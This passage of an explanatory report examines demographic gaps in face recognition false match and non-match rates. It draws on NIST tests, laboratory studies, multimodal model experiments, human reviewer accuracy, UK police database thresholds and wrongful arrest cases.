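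The table can't show a general fall in false match rates, because NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that its overall rate is 30 per million. At that setting, an algorithm that becomes better at telling people apart produces fewer false non-matches. Its owner could then raise the threshold to lower the false match rate for every group without rejecting more genuine users than before, though the ratio between groups might not change.

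NIST updated its explanation of the results for searches in December 2025. The database now contains medium-quality border photos of about 350,000 adults from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe, and the search photos are high-quality application photos. In one of NIST's examples, searches for East Asian women who were not in the database gave about 200 times as many false positives as searches for Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times that for Eastern European women. In a third, the rate was no more than 3 times that for Eastern European women.

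The first two ratios depend partly on who is in the database. It holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, and more people of one's own group mean more chances of a false match. If nearly all false positives come from a person's own group and the algorithm compares the photo with everyone, dividing by the relative size of the groups gives the gap per comparison:

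East Asian women: 200 ÷ (94,115 ÷ 27,994) ≈ 60

West African women: 19 ÷ (10,675 ÷ 27,994) ≈ 50

On these assumptions, the two gaps are about the same size, and similar to those of imperial-002 in 2019. The calculation is rough because some people have several photos in the database and some algorithms do not search this way. NIST warns that the rates don't carry over to other databases.

Some algorithms now have false match rates that differ little between groups, as a few search algorithms already did in 2019, but others still have rates that differ by a factor of 50 or more. Singal's report on the September 2026 one-to-one update also described the disparities as persistent. So the ratios have not narrowed across the industry as a whole. Whether absolute false match rates have fallen for the worst-affected groups depends largely on the thresholds that system owners choose, which NIST does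 not record in its tests.

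## Evidence from other laboratories and from systems in use

Before NIST published its report, three research teams had found similar gaps, each using its own photographs and software. Grother and colleagues listed all three teams' findings as consistent with their own.

Krishnapriya and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race*, ran two commercial and two open algorithms on US mugshots of 10,350 African Americans and 2,769 Caucasians. At a common threshold, all four algorithms produced more false matches for African Americans and generally fewer false non-matches. When the team compared the groups at equal false match rates, two algorithms appeared more accurate on Caucasians and two on African Americans.

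Cavazos and colleagues, in *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (2019), used portraits of 389 university volunteers. According to NIST's summary, they found false match rates about ten times higher for Asian faces than for Caucasian faces. Howard and colleagues, working with the US Department of Homeland Security, photographed 363 adult volunteers with 11 different cameras and tested one leading commercial algorithm. Its false match rate varied about tenfold with age, sex and race.

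These samples are far smaller than NIST's, and some of the algorithms were already outdated. But two of the three teams recruited volunteers, so the gaps are hard to blame on mislabelled identities in US government databases.

### Newer tests

NIST left out stills from surveillance footage, which police often use for searches. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, cite earlier work in which poor images produced false positive identification rates above 20% and substantial demographic disparities. Their own experiment included only Black men, so it can't compare groups, but it shows how poor images affect a threshold.

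The team blurred or shrank mugshots of 2,123 men and searched for them in databases of up to 12,926 people. With a match threshold set using good photos, the system recognised fewer than 2% of the enrolled men in the worst images. It also returned almost no wrong candidates for men who were not enrolled. So at a fixed threshold, bad images mostly cause missed matches. False matches become a risk when an investigator lowers the threshold to get any leads.

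Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, tested a different kind of software, general AI models that take both images and text. They asked nine open models to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely two photos were to show the same person, and discarded one that gave only two different scores. White faces had the highest error rate in five of the eight remaining models on one benchmark, while African faces had the highest in all eight on the other.

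These error rates use a separate threshold for each group, which is the practice NIST objected to, so they are weak evidence for even a partial reversal of NIST's finding. At a common threshold on the second benchmark, the false match rate of the most accurate model, FaceLLM-8B, ranged from about 13% to about 60% across groups. (Both rates follow from the difference and the ratio that the paper reports.) Even the lower rate is far too high for a passport gate. The model with the most even false match rates on that benchmark, Ovis1.5, was close to guessing, with an error rate of 49%. All nine models are small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading AI models.

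### What causes the false matches

One explanation is training data, since an algorithm trained on few faces from a group may not learn the features that distinguish its members. In 2011, Phillips and colleagues found that a combination of Western algorithms recognised Caucasian faces more accurately than East Asian ones, and that a combination of East Asian algorithms did the opposite. They didn't separate false matches from false non-matches. Yitu's low false match rates on Chinese faces are also consistent with this explanation.

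Krishnapriya and colleagues, however, estimated that the algorithm which told people apart about equally well in both groups had trained on five or six Caucasians for every African American. Unbalanced data therefore doesn't always make an algorithm worse at telling people in the smaller group apart, though it could still raise that group's scores. Neither NIST nor any of these studies trained one network on different mixes of faces.

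Another explanation is that some faces really are more alike. Genes shape the face, and in NIST's tests identical twins cause false matches at every practical threshold. Grother and colleagues expect the resemblance to extend to siblings and, more weakly, to distant relatives. They contrast the face with the iris, whose texture seems to depend little on genes. A 2019 study for the Department of Homeland Security found that iris systems make no more false matches among people of the same sex, age and race than across groups.

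Shared ancestry can explain why algorithms falsely match two Somali men more often than a Somali and a Pole, but not why they falsely match two Somalis more often than two Poles. That second difference arises either because Somali faces vary less or because the algorithms are worse at detecting how they vary. Yitu-003 has similar false match rates for Chinese and Polish men, which suggests that the algorithm matters a good deal.

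Pangelinan and colleagues ran each search through ten copies of one algorithm, which differed only in the random values from which training started. In the database with one photo per person, all ten copies picked the same wrong man in about 6% of searches with good photos of men who were not enrolled. So some lookalikes are not an accident of a single training run. But the copies shared their design and training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would see the same resemblance.

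Skin tone is a popular explanation for demographic differences in accuracy, but it is hard to test. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) points out that comparisons of African Americans with Caucasians combine the effects of skin tone, face shape and hairstyle conventions. A difference in accuracy between the two groups can't show which of these is responsible.

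Image quality seems to explain less of the false match gap. Krishnapriya and colleagues checked their mugshots with software that applies the international standard for passport photos. About 48% of the African-American photos passed, compared with 57% of the Caucasian ones. When the team kept only the passing photos, they mainly removed very low scores between photos of the same person, which cause false non-matches. They concluded that quality did not explain the differences between the groups' scores.

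Image quality may matter more in particular systems. The New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* records differences in false accepts for Māori and Pasifika people. Staff who reviewed the images attributed these differences at least partly to poor image quality. The overall false match rate was 0.09%, or 900 per million.

### What causes the false non-matches

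For false non-matches, the evidence points much more clearly to cameras and the passage of time. Cook and colleagues photographed 525 volunteers with different commercial systems and modelled how same-person scores depended on sex, age, height, eyewear, skin reflectance and the camera. The systems produced markedly different pictures of the same people. Volunteers who identified as Black or African American had lower same-person scores, whereas Krishnapriya and colleagues found higher scores for African Americans in mugshots. NIST found the same contrast between its border photos and its mugshots. Differences in lighting and equipment would explain both contrasts.

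The time between photos also matters. In the tests by Cook and colleagues, women's scores fell below men's when the photos were taken up to four years apart. A system that only recognises travellers for a few hours in an airport may therefore show different gaps from one that checks a passport photo.

### Who is harmed by a false match

In one-to-one verification, a false match can let an impostor use someone else's phone or passport, which puts the owner at risk. Members of a group with a high false match rate may pass their own checks as easily as anyone else, but the system protects them less well against a thief who resembles them.

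In one-to-many identification, the person a false match can harm depends on the kind of search. If an officer photographs someone in the street and searches a database, a false match can lead to that person's detention. If a detective searches with a picture of an unknown burglar, the person at risk is someone in the database who looks like the burglar, perhaps someone arrested years earlier. Grother and colleagues warn that a false match in a check for visa or passport fraud can lead to false accusation, detention or deportation.

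They call differences in the algorithm's false positive rate "immaterial" in police searches that use no threshold and always give the reviewer a fixed number of candidates.

Without a threshold, every search returns the same number of candidates, but the algorithm still determines who they are. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, describes a test of this. The laboratory searched a database with equal numbers of photos of Asian, Black and white men and women, and weighted the searches equally across the six groups. With no threshold, the top wrong candidate was a Black woman in 20% of searches and a white man in 13%. At a threshold of 0.7, 37% of the top wrong candidates returned were Black women and 4% were white men. Dropping the threshold removed most of the imbalance between these two groups, but it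 also meant that every search for someone not enrolled returned a wrong candidate.

### How well people catch the errors

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, measured how often people correct an algorithm's false matches. They used high-quality photos of about 2,090 people and set four commercial algorithms to false match rates from one in 1,000 down to one in a million. They sorted the false matches into three bands by the strictest threshold each passed, and selected the three highest-scoring pairs in each band for each algorithm.

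The 801 reviewers had no training in comparing faces. Each rated 12 pairs, nine of different people and three of the same person, on a seven-point scale. They wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the least strict band and 21% in the strictest. They also failed to recognise a third of the genuine pairs. In the strictest band, error rates differed nearly twofold between algorithms that were about equally accurate on their own.

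The paper's discussion overstates the drop in detection as more than half. Detection fell from 91.5% to 79%, while the share of missed errors more than doubled.

A stricter threshold still leaves fewer errors after review. In a million comparisons of different people, about 900 false matches fall in the least strict band and 9 in the strictest. If reviewers accept 8.5% of the 900, about 77 errors remain, and if they accept 21% of the 9, about 2 remain. The true numbers are probably lower, since the researchers chose the hardest pairs in each band.

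The study doesn't break the results down by the race of the faces, so we can't tell from it whether human review narrows or widens the gap between groups. The reviewers also didn't see the algorithm's result, which they often would at work, where it could influence them. They judged single pairs, not lists of candidates. Grother and colleagues cite a fingerprint study in which the order of candidates on a list affected examiners' errors, although there was little evidence that displayed scores did.

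### The UK police database

British police make around 25,000 face searches a month in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photos, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The ministry commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the search software, which is version 5.5 of an algorithm from the German company Cognitec.

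The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and a database of about 180,000 police photos. The table gives the false positive identification rate for each group. "Asian" here mainly means South Asian. The last row shows how often a search returned the right person when that person was in the database.

| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
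| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Right person returned | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women falls from 71.6% to 9.9%, but the ratio of their rate to that of white women grows from about 5 to about 100. The news reported the hundredfold figure, but it depends on about one false positive, since the 82 white women account for roughly 800 searches and their rate was 0.1%. One more false positive among them would have halved the ratio. The gap is not in doubt, since about one in ten searches for Black women produced a false positive at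 the 0.80 threshold.

The age pattern differs from NIST's. At 0.80, the rate was 0.1% for people aged 42 and over and 5.2% for those aged 21 to 29. This may be because three-quarters of the database's photos show people aged 40 or younger, so fewer of them are likely to resemble an older person.

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removes nearly all the false positives and lowers the correct match rate by 1.6 percentage points. Raising it to 0.90 lowers that rate by another 5.5 points, with uneven losses across racial groups. At 0.90, the system returned the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people.

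In practice, raising the threshold had a much larger effect. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that produced potential matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. These percentages don't separate correct candidates from incorrect ones, so we can't tell how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person. Police images are also often worse than the volunteers' photos, which would lower the scores of correct matches.

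The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office says the setting in use finds an enrolled person in over 99% of searches, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower in the laboratory's test.

The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test database, so a threshold that looks safe in the test may not be safe in use. If a search compares the photo with everyone, and the mix of faces is similar, an overall false positive rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would grow to nearly 20%.

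Grother and colleagues describe the same trade-off for verification. Suppose a system's owner accepts a false match rate of 0.0002 and then discovers that one group has a rate of 0.001. Raising the threshold until that group meets the target makes the system reject genuine users in every group more often. Setting a separate threshold for each group would avoid this, but the gate would then have to read from each passport which threshold to apply, and a black market might develop for passports from countries with lenient thresholds.

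A better algorithm avoids much of the trade-off. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of the planned replacement on the same volunteers. The highest score for a wrong candidate was 3,051 and the lowest for a right one was 3,981, so any threshold between them gave no errors in any group. At a much lower threshold, where 5% of all searches gave a false positive, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The differences by ethnicity were not statistically significant, but the test included 60 Black women and could easily have missed a real gap. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions of its own software had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

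### Wrongful arrests

The New York Times reported in June 2020 that Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a shop theft he did not commit. A face recognition search had wrongly linked a surveillance image to his driving licence photo.

A case like this proves that a false match can get past human review and end in an arrest, but it doesn't show how often that happens. To calculate a rate, one would need to know how many searches police ran for people of each group, how many returned a wrong candidate, and how many of those candidates police arrested. The cases that become public are the ones that a lawyer or journalist took up. An arrest also depends on what the investigators did with the match, so even a complete count of such arrests would not show how much the algorithm contributed to them.

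The lack of known cases is equally weak evidence of safety. Wilding and Boffey found that by November 2025, UK forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but there was no count of people whom police had questioned after a wrong match. A tally of arrests would also leave out Shaun Thompson, a London anti-knife-crime activist whom live cameras misidentified. He says police held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.
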